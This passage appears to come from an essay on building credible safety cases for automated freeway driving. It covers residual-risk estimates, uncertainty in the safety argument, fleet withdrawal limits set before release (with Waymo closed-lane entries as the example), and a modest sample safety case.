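Developers can also try to put a number on the residual risk. One way to write it is

total risk = Σ λᵢhᵢ + U

where λᵢ is how often a known hazard occurs, hᵢ is the average harm each time, and U is the contribution of everything unknown. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) estimates an accident rate by combining hazards on the road with errors in the car's perception and planning. In its example some parameters hardly mattered, while perception and planning errors had a large effect. That kind of result tells a developer which measurements to spend money on. The model is about intersections, which freeways lack, but the same method could be used with debris and stopped vehicles.

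Such a model estimates the sum over known hazards. U has to be estimated from driving, using the overall rate of surprises or an estimate of how many new kinds of surprise are still appearing.

The argument itself may also be wrong. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) addresses this with a network of probabilities that links questions such as whether the data are appropriate, the model is robust and the tests covered enough. The network's structure comes partly from fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures lead to one another.

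Doubts of this sort can dominate the result. Suppose a safety case puts the rate of serious failures at r, but there is a 5% chance that one of its assumptions is false and the real rate is 100 times higher. The expected rate is then

0.95r + 0.05 × 100r = 5.95r

and about 84% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Improving the detector's test score would barely change the total. The difficulty is in finding the 5%. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the calculation of confidence as a research topic and expect engineers to rely on judgement in many cases. A probability that an engineer has guessed can look as solid as one from a million miles of driving once both are in the same model.

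### Limits set before release

All of this still leaves some risk that developers discover only once the vehicles are in service. Nolte and colleagues argue that residual risk can be reduced but never eliminated, and that in severe cases a company must be prepared to ground its fleet until it has fixed the problem. That decision will be easier to make promptly if the company has set a limit on acceptable risk before release.

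Suppose a company's fleet drives a million freeway miles a week, and the company claims in its safety case that its vehicles enter a closed lane at most once per 5 million miles. It should then expect at most 0.8 entries in four weeks. The company could promise to leave the freeways if there are four or more entries in a four-week period. If the claim is true and entries are independent, the chance of that happening in a given period is at most about 1%. If the real rate is ten times the claimed maximum, the chance is about 96%.

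Waymo has not published a limit like this. Its cars entered closed lanes eight times from 1 October to 6 November 2026, so they would have reached a limit of four entries in any four weeks by 6 November at the latest. A pause at that point might have prevented the three entries on 9 November, if the company had learned of the earlier ones promptly.

Entries also come in clusters, and one badly laid out work zone could cause enough of them in a night to exceed the limit. Pausing would still be sensible, even if a company called the cluster a statistical accident, because the road crew would have faced the danger several times.

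Monitoring works best for failures that are fairly frequent and not too harmful. For very rare disasters, developers need measurements that show trouble before a crash. After a car passes close to an object, its recording can show how far away the object was when the detector first reported it. If obstacles that should be detected at 85 metres are repeatedly detected only at 60, the company can act before the car hits one. Objects that the car never detects would still be missing from the log.

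### A safety case the evidence can support

With these methods, a developer could replace the opening safety case with a more modest one:

1. The cars drive only on named freeways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 48 mph. The operator can check each of these conditions. The ODD description does not claim to list what the cars may meet there.
2. From 50 metres away, the cars detect stationary solid objects at least 15 centimetres high. They missed none of 300 objects that the developers had not seen before and that testers chose at random from police reports of debris. The miss rate for such objects in those conditions is therefore probably below 1%.
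3. For lane closures, traffic breaks, people on foot and wrong-way drivers, the whole vehicle has passed tests of how it behaves. The case makes no claim about arrangements outside those tests.
4. In n supervised miles on these freeways with this software, no serious failure occurred, including any that the supervisor prevented. The rate is therefore probably below 3/n per mile, whether or not anyone had foreseen the cause.
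5. The company tracks named indicators, has published the limits at which it will withdraw the cars, and will approve each software update again before release.
6. Therefore the risk is acceptable for the next n/10 miles, after which the company must review the case.

The main change is in the last line. At the upper limit of 3/n, the fleet would average 0.3 serious failures over another n/10 miles, so its exposure grows only as fast as the evidence. Someone still has to decide whether 0.3 is acceptable, and a regulator is better placed to do that than the developer. The miles also have to be representative. A million miles in summer would provide little evidence about driving in the low sun of December, and a large software update would require restarting the count, at least in part.

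The case is commercially unattractive because a car limited to 48 mph could use most freeways only in congestion, much like the first systems approved under the UN's 60 km/h limit. To drive at 65 mph, the developer would have to raise the distance in the second claim from 50 metres to 85 and repeat the trials at that distance.
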